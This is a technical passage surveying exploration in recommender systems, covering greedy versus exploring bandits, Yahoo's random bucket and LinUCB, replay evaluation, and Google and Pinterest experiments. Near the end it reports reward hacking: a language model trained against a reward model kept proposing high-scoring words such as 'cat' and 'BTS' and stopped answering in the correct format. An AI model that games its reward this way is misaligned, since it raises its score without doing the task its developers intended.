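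The key condition, covariate diversity, concerns the mix of visitors. Whatever the current estimates are, they divide visitors into those for whom one option looks better and those for whom the other does. The condition requires each group to be common enough, and varied enough in every feature, to keep the estimates improving. Formally, if $X$ is the list of a visitor's features, the smallest eigenvalue of

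$$\mathbb{E}\left[XX^{\top}\,\mathbb{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\right]$$

must be at least some positive number $\lambda_0$ for every direction $u$. Each option then gets at least a fixed share of all visits, $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$, where $x_{\max}$ is the largest possible length of $X$. This is far more than the logarithmic number of trials that a weak option receives from an exploring algorithm in a simple bandit.

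Experiments support this too. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) turned more than 500 classification datasets into bandit problems by letting each algorithm choose a label and revealing only whether that label was right. A method based on confidence bounds did best overall, and the greedy method came a close second. On 330 held-out datasets, with their preferred way of scoring rewards, the greedy method beat epsilon-greedy significantly more often than it lost, by a margin of 54 datasets, and trailed the confidence-bound method by 7. When they tuned every method separately on each dataset, however, the greedy method trailed the best exploring method by 93. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) gives theoretical support for the greedy method, again for sufficiently varied visitors.

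So the objection is serious when the setting doesn't change, and epsilon-greedy in particular often explores more than it needs to. But neither the proof nor the experiments cover drift. Bastani and colleagues assume that visitors always come from the same population and that the weights never change. Bietti and colleagues shuffled their datasets and deliberately excluded non-stationarity.

Changing weights are the easier problem to fix. A greedy system that averages all its past data will respond slowly to a shift in tastes, just like the upper confidence bound method that stayed with a faded option. But if covariate diversity holds, the system keeps getting fresh data on both options, so using only a recent window of data or discounting older data could let it keep up. The proof could plausibly be extended to this case, but none of these papers does so. Bastani and colleagues mention research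 on pricing in which shifts in demand help a greedy seller explore. They add that a seller learns about the same demand curve at every price, while a recommender learns only about the option it shows.

The diversity condition is harder to maintain. It fails if the model includes a constant term, because one video can then look better than the other for every visitor. Drift can easily cause this. If the concert becomes unpopular with everyone for a month, the greedy system stops showing it and gets no data when its popularity recovers. The proof by Garivier and Moulines uses the same case, in which a neglected option improves while the favorite's results stay the same.

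Item turnover raises a further problem because the strongest guarantee for the greedy method covers only two permanent options. With more than two, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the method succeeds with some probability. A new video has no data of its own, so whether a greedy system ever shows it depends on the starting estimate the designers give it. If that estimate is lower than the current favorite's for every visitor, the system never shows the video.

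When diversity may be lacking, Bastani and colleagues offer a compromise called Greedy-First, which begins without exploring and keeps testing whether its estimates are improving at the expected rate. If they are not, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm. In a setting that doesn't change, this reduces exploration on average and keeps the best long-run rate. Under drift, the test would have to run forever and distinguish an option that lacks varied data from one whose rewards have changed.

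Even where greedy choice earns as much as exploration, its logs are less useful later. Bietti and colleagues point out that the greedy method and their winning confidence-bound method both choose actions without randomness, which makes their logs unfit for later off-policy experiments. The best exploring method in their tuned comparison randomizes its choices, so a company could reuse its logs to evaluate the next policy.

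## The Yahoo front page: choosing among short-lived news articles

On a news page, both the audience's interest and the list of available items change within hours. Yahoo's front page had a panel called the Today module that showed four articles, one of them in a prominent top position. Editors originally chose all four by hand. *Online Models for Content Optimization* (Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, 2008) describes the system that had taken over the choice for several hundred million visits a day. Research on this page helped bring contextual bandits into large-scale use.

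### Articles that last a few hours

Editors still supplied the articles. They kept a pool of 16 and replaced some every few hours. Each article lasted 6 to 8 hours, so the system had to evaluate roughly 50 to 60 new articles a day.

An article's click rate, the share of displays that led to a click, also changed over time. It declined while the article stayed in the top position, as more and more visitors had already seen it. The system caused part of this decline, because showing the article less often would have slowed it. Click rates also varied with the time of day. Agarwal and Chen (2010) found such time effects even in traffic that received articles at random.

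The Yahoo team first tried to predict click rates from article categories, title keywords and visitors' age, gender and location. The predictions worked poorly, partly because articles with the same features had very different click rates. The team therefore tracked each article's click rate separately and updated the estimates every five minutes.

### A permanent slice of random traffic

To get data on every article, the system sent a small random share of visits to a "random bucket," where the articles took turns in the top position regardless of performance. Most other visitors saw the article with the highest estimated click rate. This is close to epsilon-greedy, except that the choice of that article could change only once every five minutes.

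Each article received 300 to 400 views in the random bucket every five minutes. For 16 articles, that is 1.4 to 1.8 million views a day, less than 1 percent of the traffic. If an article's true click rate is 5 percent, an estimate from 350 views has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is too large to tell similar articles apart. An hour of views reduces the error to about 0.3 points, but by then the click rate may have changed.

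Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by modeling the movement. In its simplest form, their model is

$$y_t = o_t + \mu_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \beta_t + \text{noise}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the log-odds of a click in interval $t$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of clicks to views without a click. The term $o_t$ corrects for the time of day, $\mu_t$ is the article's underlying level, and $\beta_t$ is its current trend. If an article starts with a click rate of 5 percent and its trend is −0.02 per interval, the predicted click rate an hour later is 4 percent. The trend can change too, and the model gives less weight to older observations.

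The random bucket had to be permanent because new articles kept arriving and the current favorite kept losing its appeal. The system promoted an article from the random bucket once its score exceeded the favorite's. Data from the bucket also showed how click rates varied over the day, without the distortion caused by showing some articles mainly at certain hours. When the team instead updated its models with data from the editors' choices, the results were poor.

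In a month-long live test, the new system raised click rates by 30 to 60 percent over the editors' choices. The gain came mainly from more people clicking rather than a few people clicking more. Agarwal (2011) later quoted Yahoo's chief executive as saying that the module's click rate had more than doubled. The live test ran all the methods side by side, but the chief executive's figure compares different periods, so other changes to the page could have contributed to it.

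Personalized versions of the system did no better than showing everyone the most popular article. Editors had chosen articles with broad appeal, and when an article was especially popular with one group, the pool usually contained another that the same group liked even more. The team estimated that personalizing by age and gender could have raised the click rate by at most about 1 percent.

### LinUCB, step by step

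A random bucket gives a failing article as many views as a promising one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proposed LinUCB, an upper confidence bound method whose uncertainty bonus depends on both the article and the visitor. It describes the visitor by a list of numbers $x$ and gives each article $a$ the score

$$x^{\top}\hat{\theta}_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}.$$

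The first term is the predicted click rate, a weighted sum of the visitor's features. The second is the bonus, which is large when few similar visitors have seen the article. The matrix $A_a$ summarizes the features of visitors who have seen the article. It starts as the identity matrix, and each showing adds $xx^{\top}$. The vector $b_a$ is the sum of the features of everyone who clicked, and the weights are $\hat{\theta}_a = A_a^{-1}b_a$. The amount of exploration is set by $\alpha$.

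Suppose two numbers describe each visitor, one for interest in sports and one for interest in politics, and the next visitor is $x = (0.8,\ 0.2)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every earlier visitor cared about only one of the two. An established article has had 99 showings to sports readers, with 6 clicks, and 399 to politics readers, with 40 clicks. A newer article has had 24 showings to sports readers, with 2 clicks, and 3 to politics readers, with none. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are:

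| | Weights $\hat{\theta}_a$ | Predicted click rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established article | (0.06, 0.10) | 0.068 | 0.040 | 0.108 |
| Newer article | (0.08, 0) | 0.064 | 0.094 | 0.158 |

LinUCB shows the newer article, although its predicted click rate is slightly lower. The article's score for similar visitors then falls to 0.155 if the visitor doesn't click, or rises to 0.189 if they do. After 21 showings in a row to such visitors without a click, LinUCB would switch to the established article. An article with no data would start with a score of 0.41 for this visitor, so LinUCB tries new articles almost immediately.

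The theory gives an $\alpha$ of about 2.4 for 95 percent confidence, but Li and colleagues noted that such values may be too cautious and tuned $\alpha$ on a day of data instead. They also built a hybrid version that adds weights shared by all articles, so a click on one politics article raises the predicted click rate of other politics articles for similar readers.

LinUCB has no mechanism for forgetting old data. It can still work for news because articles are short-lived, and an article's data become irrelevant once it leaves the pool. This does not help with an article whose click rate falls while it is still in the pool. The hybrid version also has weights shared across articles, which remain after individual articles leave. Li and colleagues left changes in users' interests to future work.

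### How much LinUCB gained

Using logs from Yahoo's random bucket in May 2009, Li and colleagues tuned the methods on 4.7 million visits from one day and compared them on about 36 million from a later week. They reduced more than 1,000 raw features of each visitor to six numbers, five of which measured how closely the visitor matched each of five groups of readers.

They reported two click rates for each method, one for the traffic on which the method explores and one for the rest, usually the larger part, where the system always shows the article with the highest estimated click rate. The table gives both as multiples of the click rate from random choice, first with all the data and then when the methods could learn from only 1 percent of it.

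| Method | Main traffic, all data | Exploring traffic, all data | Main traffic, 1% of data | Exploring traffic, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 | 1.139 |
| Upper confidence bound, no features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 | 1.220 |
| Epsilon-greedy, separate weights | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 | 1.183 |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 | 1.197 |
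| Epsilon-greedy, hybrid | 1.739 | 1.521 | 1.342 | 1.200 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 | 1.446 |

In the best-known result, LinUCB got 12.5 percent more clicks than epsilon-greedy without features. Most of this gain came from personalization. Epsilon-greedy with the same features was 10.8 percent ahead of the version without them, and LinUCB, with its guided exploration, got only about 1.5 percent more clicks than that. Guided exploration made a bigger difference on the traffic used for exploration, where LinUCB got 26 percent more clicks than epsilon-greedy with the same features.

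With 1 percent of the data, the hybrid LinUCB outperformed epsilon-greedy without features by 20 percent and epsilon-greedy with the same features by 10 percent. Guided exploration is therefore most useful where data are scarce, as on a site with many articles and few visitors.

The table also shows that choosing articles at random gets about 44 percent fewer clicks than the best method. If 1 percent of visits receive random articles, the whole page therefore loses about 0.4 percent of its clicks.

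The gain from personalization is surprising, since the live test in 2008 had found none. The pool of articles may have become more varied by 2009, or the new way of grouping readers may have captured their tastes better. The newer result also came from logged data rather than a live test, so its reliability depends on how Li and colleagues used the logs.

### Replaying the log

The method they used, replay evaluation, tests a new algorithm on a log of random choices:

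1. Take the next visit in the log, which records the visitor's features, the article shown and whether the visitor clicked.
2. Find out which article the new algorithm would have shown, given what it has learned so far.
3. If it is the same article, count the result and let the algorithm learn from it. If not, skip the visit completely.

With $K$ articles in the pool, the random choice matches the algorithm's choice once in $K$ visits on average, whichever article the algorithm prefers. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample. Basic importance sampling evaluates a fixed policy, while replay can also test an algorithm that changes as it learns.

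Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, examined how reliable replay is. Their main log held about 40 million visits, with about 20 articles available at a time, so replay would keep about 2 million visits. For a fixed policy with a click rate of 5 percent, their error bound is about 0.016 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. This kind of bound doesn't hold for all learning algorithms. For example, if an algorithm chooses which article to show forever based on the first visitor, a single replay shows only one of the possible outcomes, however long the log is.

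The proof that replay is unbiased assumes that visits are independent and come from the same distribution, so nothing changes over time. Li and colleagues acknowledged that Yahoo's page violated this assumption, because articles came and went and people visited repeatedly. Someone who sees the same article all morning becomes less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random bucket keep seeing different articles. To reduce this difference, the team counted consecutive views of the same article by one person as a single view.

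Skipping visits also makes the world appear to change faster. A live algorithm could learn from every visit during an article's eight hours in the pool. In a replay with 20 articles, the same algorithm learns from only one visit in 20, but articles age just as fast. This probably favors algorithms that learn quickly, so replay may overstate their advantage on a page with plenty of traffic.

Replay nevertheless agreed well with live results. For a policy that showed everyone the current favorite, replayed and live click rates were very close on each of ten days. For algorithms that kept learning, unlogged business rules changed the live results, so the team checked whether the ratio of replayed to live click rates was the same for different algorithms. They plotted the daily ratios of two algorithms against each other, so that a slope of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The slope was 1.019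 for two simple algorithms and 1.113 when one was personalized. An error of around 11 percent would be almost as large as LinUCB's 12.5 percent gain, so the size of that gain is less certain than one would expect from so much data.

Yahoo also released random-bucket data to outside researchers. According to the 2013 review *Content Recommendation on Web Portals*, this was the first public dataset suitable for testing how well a whole recommendation method performs, rather than only how well it predicts clicks.

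### When forgetting leads to too much exploration

Sliding windows and discounting make a system retry neglected options, but old news rarely becomes popular again. In an October 2024 workshop paper, *Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits for News Recommendations*, Daniëls and Goethals tested these methods on a simulated news site. The site published 300 articles over a simulated week, each lasting three days, with about 135 available at a time. Each recommendation contained three articles. Even popular articles had click rates of about 0.5 percent, which usually fell as the articles aged.

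The table shows the percentage of possible clicks each method obtained in the busier of two simulations, where 100 percent means always showing the three best articles.

| Method | No forgetting | Window over all traffic | Window for each article | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 65.9 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 77.5 |
| Upper confidence bound | 81.6 | 62.6 | 86.8 | 53.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 77.8 | 33.7 | 81.4 | 27.7 |

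When a window over all traffic discards old data, upper confidence bound methods and Thompson sampling keep retrying articles they had rejected, which wastes many showings when 135 articles are available. Epsilon-greedy avoids this because its amount of exploration is fixed, so discarding old data only helps it detect sooner that its top article is losing popularity. Yahoo's original system was similar because its model discounted old data while the random bucket set the amount of exploration.

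A separate window for each article works better. It holds the article's most recent showings, however old they are. New data quickly replace old data on a popular article, while the poor record of a rejected article remains in its window.

One of the best methods in the simulation did almost no deliberate exploration. It gave each new article a low starting estimate, always showed the articles with the highest estimates, and gave more weight to recent results. It showed new articles only when the estimates for its favorites fell below the starting estimate, and because the favorites declined over time, it did not get stuck on them. It obtained 87.3 percent of possible clicks, about the same as the best upper confidence bound method.

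Yahoo had far more data per article, which explains why its permanent exploration seems to conflict with this result. In the quieter simulation, dividing all showings equally would give each article about 2,000 in its lifetime, or about ten clicks at a click rate of 0.5 percent. Yahoo's random bucket alone gave each article between 20,000 and 40,000 views. Yahoo could therefore test every article, whereas a smaller site can only try to find some good ones before they expire.

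Daniëls and Goethals also tried to direct exploration with an outside signal, such as the page views an article receives through social media or newsletters. Their method, OP-Greedy, ranks articles by this signal and sets the starting estimate of the article with rank $r$ to

$$Q_{\text{low}} + (Q_{\text{high}} - Q_{\text{low}})\,e^{-r/\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how far down the ranking the optimism extends. With a low estimate of 0.1 percent, a high estimate of 1 percent and $\gamma = 5$, the top article starts at about 0.84 percent and the twentieth at 0.12 percent. The system therefore tries the top article soon and may never try the twentieth.

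In the busier simulation, OP-Greedy obtained 92.4 percent of possible clicks with an accurate signal and 86.7 percent with a poor one. The study created this signal by adding random noise to the true click rates instead of using real page views, which may also be systematically misleading, for example because editors promoted some articles more than others. The simulation also assumed immediate feedback and generally falling click rates. A site that explored this little could miss an old article that became relevant again after a new event.

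### What publishers report from live systems

Onet, a Polish news site with about 6 million monthly users, uses bandits in its live recommendations. *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Radziszewski and Ociepka) reports live tests on the recommendations below Onet's articles, scored by a business measure that the company does not name. Choosing at random, which is pure exploration, scored 35 percent lower than Thompson sampling. Running Thompson sampling separately for groups of readers with similar tastes raised the score by 22 percent. Combining these groups with two models of article similarity and individual taste raised it by 44 percent over plain Thompson sampling. The tests compare whole systems, so they do not isolate the value of exploration.

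More exploration does not always help. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reviews earlier live tests of news recommenders, including a month-long test of a reinforcement learning system whose features included increased exploration. The system as a whole increased the click rate and the variety of articles people read, but not all of its features brought the expected gains.

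The New York Times uses contextual bandits on its home page, and algorithms now help fill nearly half of it. Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), written by members of the newspaper's recommendation team, describes a rule called exposure minimums, under which every story is shown a set number of times before the bandit controls its placement. Editors asked for this because they worried that some stories would get too little exposure, but the rule also gives the bandit data on every new story. Editors can also pin a story to the top, or boost it so that it starts there and gradually moves down until the bandit sets its position.

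The Times reports that higher minimums usually reduce overall engagement, because they limit how often the algorithm can show what readers prefer. The newspaper sets the minimum through live tests and discussions with its editors, so the amount of exploration depends partly on how much exposure the editors think each story deserves.

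## Short-video recommendation at Google: measuring the benefit of exploration

Yahoo's editors supplied about 60 new articles a day, few enough for the system to test every one. A large video platform receives far more new videos than it can test, and the people who benefit most from finding a good one may be users who weren't shown it during testing. Su, Wang and colleagues at Google set out to measure this wider benefit on a short-video platform with billions of users in their 2024 paper *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. They do not name the platform, though some of the researchers behind the later Google papers below work at YouTube.

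### Why an ordinary A/B test shows only the cost

An A/B test gives one random group of users a new version of a system, while a control group keeps the old one. The comparison is fair only if what happens in one group does not affect the other. Exploration breaks this condition because both groups get recommendations from the same pool of videos. If people in the exploring group like an unknown video, the system learns that it is good and starts recommending it to the control group too.

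Suppose exploration reduces plays by $c$ a day for each person in the exploring group, and its discoveries add $b$ plays a day for each person on the platform. Compared with no exploration, daily plays per person change by $b - c$ in the exploring group and by $b$ in the control group. The test measures the difference between the groups, which is $-c$ however large $b$ is. Su and colleagues note that ordinary tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement or a negative one.

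A small test also yields few discoveries. If a full launch would give each new video 1,000 exploratory showings, a test on 1 percent of users that explores the whole catalogue gives each video only 10. If each viewer has a 5 percent chance of responding well, a video gets half a positive response on average, which provides almost no information about its quality.

### Splitting the videos as well as the users

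Su and colleagues solve both problems by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, the exploring group might consist of a random 5 percent of users and a random 5 percent of videos, and the control group of a different 5 percent of each. Users see only videos from their own group, so a discovery in one group can't reach the other. The exploring group supplies 5 percent of the exploratory showings of a full launch, but spreads them over only 5 percent of the videos, so each video still gets 1,000 showings, as it would in a full launch.

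The researchers can then count how many videos find an audience in each group. Their measure, the discoverable corpus, has two settings, a number of interactions $X$ and a number of days $Y$:

$$DC_{X,Y} = \text{number of videos with more than } X \text{ positive interactions in } Y \text{ days after exploration}.$$

Counting starts only after a video has left the exploration system and has to compete for showings like any other. Without this rule, a system could raise its score just by showing people poor videos.

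In seven days, exploration increased the number of videos that passed 100 interactions by 119.4 percent and the number that passed 1,000 by 58.5 percent. Over three months, the increase at the higher thresholds was about 50 percent, so the effect lasted beyond a short burst of attention for new videos.

The smaller gain at 1,000 interactions suggests that the videos added by exploration were less successful than those that found an audience without it. If exploration added videos without displacing any that the control system would have found, an added video that passed 100 interactions was about half as likely to pass 1,000 as one of the others (0.585/1.194 = 0.49). The count could also rise because the same amount of attention was spread over more videos, so a higher count does not by itself show that users were better off.

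Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, rejected this design for practical reasons that Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give in *PinEqualizer*. Pinterest has three main products, each drawing on several collections of images, videos and goods for sale, and dividing all of them consistently would cost too much. A test on 5 percent of the catalogue also can't show how users would respond with the full catalogue available. And since a small catalogue makes the service worse for everyone in the test, the company could run fewer tests at once.

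Their alternative keeps the ordinary split of users but measures how many positive responses under-explored items receive. An item is under-explored if it has neither "graduated" nor been dropped from exploration. It graduates when it has collected enough positive responses for its engagement rate to become predictable, and Pinterest drops it if even the upper end of its estimated engagement rate is too low. Some leakage remains because an item that gains attention in the exploring group may then gain it in the control group too, which makes the improvement look smaller. Gudmundsson and colleagues consider this effect minimal, partly because graduated items are excluded from the next day's count.

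This metric is quick and works with the full catalogue, but it tracks progress toward discovery without measuring how valuable the discoveries are. A system could improve its score just by showing more untested items, so Pinterest also sets strict limits on how much engagement each change can lose.

### Does a larger catalogue help users?

Su and colleagues approached this question from the opposite direction, by hiding random parts of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. Those users' engagement fell. An ordinary split of users works here because hiding a video from one group does not change what the other group can see.

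Since removing videos hurts, adding them may help. This is a hypothesis, and Su and colleagues present it as one. Gudmundsson and colleagues are more confident, and call the link between a larger explored catalogue and higher engagement well established. But adding videos could help less than removing them hurts, for two reasons.

The first is diminishing returns. If a catalogue's value grows with the logarithm of its size, removing half of the catalogue lowers its value by 0.69 units, while enlarging it by half raises its value by only 0.41. The difference matters little for small changes, since removing a tenth lowers the value by 0.105 and adding a tenth raises it by 0.095.

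The kind of video involved probably matters more. Random removal takes away popular videos, new uploads from favorite channels and the next episode of a series someone is following. Exploration adds videos the ordinary system had overlooked, and the threshold results suggest these are less likely to become popular. The removal experiment therefore probably overstates the value of adding the same number of videos.

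On the other hand, exploration brings in new videos, which may be especially valuable when tastes drift. Pinterest studies the effect of fresh content in a long-running experiment. One group of users sees only content created before the experiment began. The other also sees new content, but the system randomly removes an equal amount from that group's catalogue to keep both catalogues the same size. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from replacing old content with new rather than from having more content.

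In the 2025 experiment, the group with new content had 18.5 percent more shopping sessions. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that this was 5.3 times the gain in other sessions in North America, which would imply a gain of about 3.5 percent in those sessions. Shopping probably depends more on new items because merchants upload products in bulk, and few users have yet saved them to the collections that help the system find related items.

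This is better evidence for addition than the removal experiment, but it measures the value of fresh content, some of which would have found an audience without deliberate exploration. Between 2024 and 2025, while Pinterest was improving its exploration, the overall gain from fresh content grew by 24 percent in North America and 49 percent elsewhere. This growth is consistent with a benefit from exploration, but the supply of new content may also have improved, and a comparison between years can't separate the two effects.

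### The neural linear bandit

LinUCB calculates uncertainty from a list of features, but a large platform predicts responses with a deep neural network, for which calculating exact uncertainty takes a great deal of computation. Su and colleagues adopted the neural linear bandit, which reduces this computation by treating everything before the network's last layer as a fixed description of a user and a video. It calculates uncertainty only for the final step, which is a simple weighted sum.

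Let $x$ stand for the user, the video and the situation, and $\phi(x)$ for the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces from them. After $N$ observations, the posterior variance of the prediction, meaning its remaining uncertainty given the data, is

$$s^2(x) = \sigma^2\,\phi(x)^{\top}\left(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}\right)^{-1}\phi(x),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the responses and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The variance is small if the system has seen many similar combinations of user and video. The system then uses Thompson sampling, with draws from a bell curve with variance $s^2(x)$ around the network's own prediction.

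Suppose $\phi$ has only two numbers, $\sigma$ is 1, and the matrix in the formula has 1,000 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the system has much more data about the first number than about the second. A familiar kind of video with $\phi = (1, 0)$ has a variance of 0.001, and an unusual one with $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$ has a variance of 0.064. For responses such as clicks, the draw is on the log-odds scale. If the network gives both videos a 10 percent chance of a play, draws within one standard deviation range from 9.7 to 10.3 percent for the familiar video and from 7.9 to 12.5 percent for the unusual one. The unusual video will therefore sometimes rank well above where its prediction alone would place it.

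The system uses a single matrix for all videos, whereas Yahoo's LinUCB had one for each article, so a new video gets a usable estimate of uncertainty as soon as the network can represent it. But the estimate covers only uncertainty in the network's last layer, so it will be too low for an unusual video whose representation closely resembles those of familiar ones.

Su and colleagues tested the method live for six weeks on 0.3 percent of traffic. People engaged more with recently uploaded videos and with a wider range of topics. The trial was far too small to have much effect on a catalogue shared by billions of users, so these gains are best read as direct effects on the people in the trial. *Multi-Task Neural Linear Bandit for Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same team, extended the method to systems that predict several kinds of response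 at once.

Pinterest uses the same variance formula, but as an upper confidence bonus instead of a random draw. Its engineers found that exploration varied with $N$, the amount of data used to build the matrix, because uncertainty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. They therefore multiply the bonus by $\sqrt{N/N_0}$, where $N_0$ is a fixed reference size. Four times as much data halves the uncertainty but doubles the multiplier, so the two cancel. Since Pinterest also updates the matrix with the latest data, exploration does not fade as it would in a system designed for unchanging conditions.

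In some places Pinterest uses a simpler bonus, $\alpha/\sqrt{1 + \beta n}$, where $n$ is the number of times an item has been shown. With $\beta = 0.01$, the bonus falls to half its starting value after 300 showings. On one Pinterest product, this bonus raised engagement with under-explored items by 3.1 percent, and replacing it with the neural linear version added 5.3 percent.

Other changes had larger effects. A separate pool of unexplored items raised the same measure by 16.9 percent, and better features for ranking raised it by 18.5 percent. The ranking model had relied heavily on past engagement, which new items lack, so it underestimated them. Pinterest now randomly hides these engagement figures during training so that the model learns to use content as well. Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that fixing such errors reduces the need for explicit exploration and the short-term losses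 it causes. The percentages come from separate launches, so they can't be used to rank the methods precisely, but they suggest that biased predictions account for part of what looks like a shortage of exploration.

Google has also found a way to get more benefit from fewer exploratory showings. A recommender normally looks for the best video for each user, which can leave a new video with a poorly matched first audience. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter that withholds a new video from users likely to enjoy it much less than its average viewer. The system keeps a running estimate of the video's satisfaction rate, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and excludes users whose predicted satisfaction is below $\mu - 2\sigma$.

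For example, suppose the system's starting belief is equivalent to 2 satisfied viewers out of 10. After 4 satisfied viewers in 10 showings, $\mu$ is 0.30 and $\sigma$ is 0.10, so the filter withholds the video only from people whose predicted satisfaction is below 0.10. After 40 satisfied viewers in 100 showings, $\mu$ is 0.38 and $\sigma$ is 0.046, and the cutoff rises to 0.29. The filter lets almost anyone see a video at first and becomes more selective with more evidence.

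A platform can find more videos worth recommending widely with less exploration if it chooses their first audience well. In a live test that split both users and videos, the filter cut exploratory showings by 20 percent, while the number of videos ready for wider recommendation rose by 10 percent, which is about 38 percent more such videos per exploratory showing. Satisfaction with the explored videos also rose.

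### Exploration for the user's own benefit

The main benefit of exploration described so far comes through the catalogue. An exploratory recommendation can also benefit the person who receives it by introducing a new interest. An ordinary A/B test can measure this benefit because it stays largely with that person. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of exploration at Google in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*. Their study is the basis for the argument, mentioned at the start, that exploration can improve users' experience fairly soon.

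The original recommender chose from 10 million popular items and used reinforcement learning to maximize total reward over a user's visits. The researchers tried three changes to it. The first rewarded the system for spreading its choices more evenly over all items. The second multiplied the reward by four when a user enjoyed an item on a topic they had not interacted with in the past week. The third marked each such item in the user's history so that the system could follow up on the new interest.

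The table compares the methods on past data. Accuracy measures how well the system finds items that people go on to choose. Diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that belong to different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommended items that a person responded to and that belonged to a topic new to them.

| Method | Accuracy | Diversity | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
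| More even choices | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Bonus for new topics | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Bonus and marker | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

Making the system's choices more even produced almost the same diversity as the topic bonus, but only the bonus increased serendipity. In live tests, only the bonus significantly improved the main measure of users' enjoyment, even though the system with the bonus had a tenth lower accuracy on past data than the original. Chen and colleagues hypothesize from these results that serendipity drives long-term satisfaction, but a handful of systems is too few to establish this. A version that gave the bonus for new content providers instead of new topics had no measurable effect on enjoyment.

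Over the six weeks of the bonus test, the gap between the groups in the number of topics people engaged with kept growing. A two-week test of the marker found a further improvement, and more users went from casual (active on one to four days out of 14) to core. But the test was no longer than the period used to define casual and core users, so it gives little evidence of whether the change lasted. A growing range of interests might also mean that the system was changing what people wanted, which a later section examines.

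### Language models that suggest new interests

All these systems learn mainly from what people have already watched on the platform, so it is hard for them to suggest an interest that few users have reached through their viewing there. Since 2024, Google has used the general knowledge in large language models to propose such interests.

A language model would be too slow and expensive to search billions of videos for each visitor. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore had the model choose topics and a conventional recommender choose the videos. They sorted videos into 761 topic clusters and represented each user by two clusters from their recent history. Google's Gemini model proposed a new cluster in advance for each of the 761 × 761 = 579,121 possible pairs. When someone opened the service, the system only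 had to look up the proposed cluster in a table and let the recommender pick videos from it. In one training example, the recent clusters are about buses and tropical fruit, and the next one is about sharks and other sea life.

The team trained the model on only 7,610 examples of people taking up a new interest, ten for each cluster. When the examples were instead a random sample, the model suggested a few common topics far too often. In live tests, the version trained on ten examples per cluster recommended more videos from topics new to the user than any existing system, and users responded about as well as they did to systems designed purely to exploit. More people engaged with many different topics in a week, and total watch time rose. The main limitation is that the model knows little about each user. It uses only two recent clusters, and using three would require about 441 million table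 entries.

At this stage the language model supplied new ideas but did not learn from users' responses to them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train it on that feedback in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*. They first retrained the model directly to propose topics that a second model, trained on users' responses, would score highly. This led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The language model kept proposing high-scoring words such as "cat," "BTS" and "toys." After 5,000 training steps, the share of its answers in the correct format had fallen from over 99 percent to 2 percent.

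The team then used separate models for the two jobs. One proposes five times as many new topics as the system needs, and the other picks those that similar users have liked. The second model learns from many comparisons between topics. For example, wildlife documentaries did better than boats among people who had watched videos about photography and dogs. Selecting topics this way made the recommendations slightly less novel but more popular. They still contained a larger share of new topics than any other source on the platform, including one based on a neural linear bandit. Google put the system into regular use.

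A separate system analyzes the video itself. In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in their logs that people were more satisfied when the next video was on a different narrow topic within the same broad one than when it stayed on the same narrow topic. They trained a model to suggest such moves based on four still frames of the current video. In a live test of more than 30 days, the model increased the number of people who spent over ten minutes a day on the platform. To keep the cost manageable, it analyzes only the most popular videos, which account for 80 percent of showings. It can therefore lead someone to a new interest from a popular video, but not from a newly uploaded one that few people have seen.

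*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table with a description of each user. A small model summarizes the user's viewing history in words and suggests three new interests related to each existing one. The system prepares this description in the background for the next visit, so nobody has to wait for it. On each request, it randomly picks one existing interest and one new one, then finds videos for both. In a live test at Google lasting more than 30 days, the system raised both watch time and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04 percent.

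Videos found through the new interests were shown 40.9 percent less often than those found through existing interests, but people were 13.6 percent more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking system, which makes the final choice, has trouble surfacing novel videos. The figures are also consistent with a ranking system that works well. If it selects only the strongest exploratory videos, those will do better than average, and the ones it rejected might have done badly. A fairer test would show a random sample of the rejected videos. Another approach is to reserve places for exploratory items, as the television service in the next section does.

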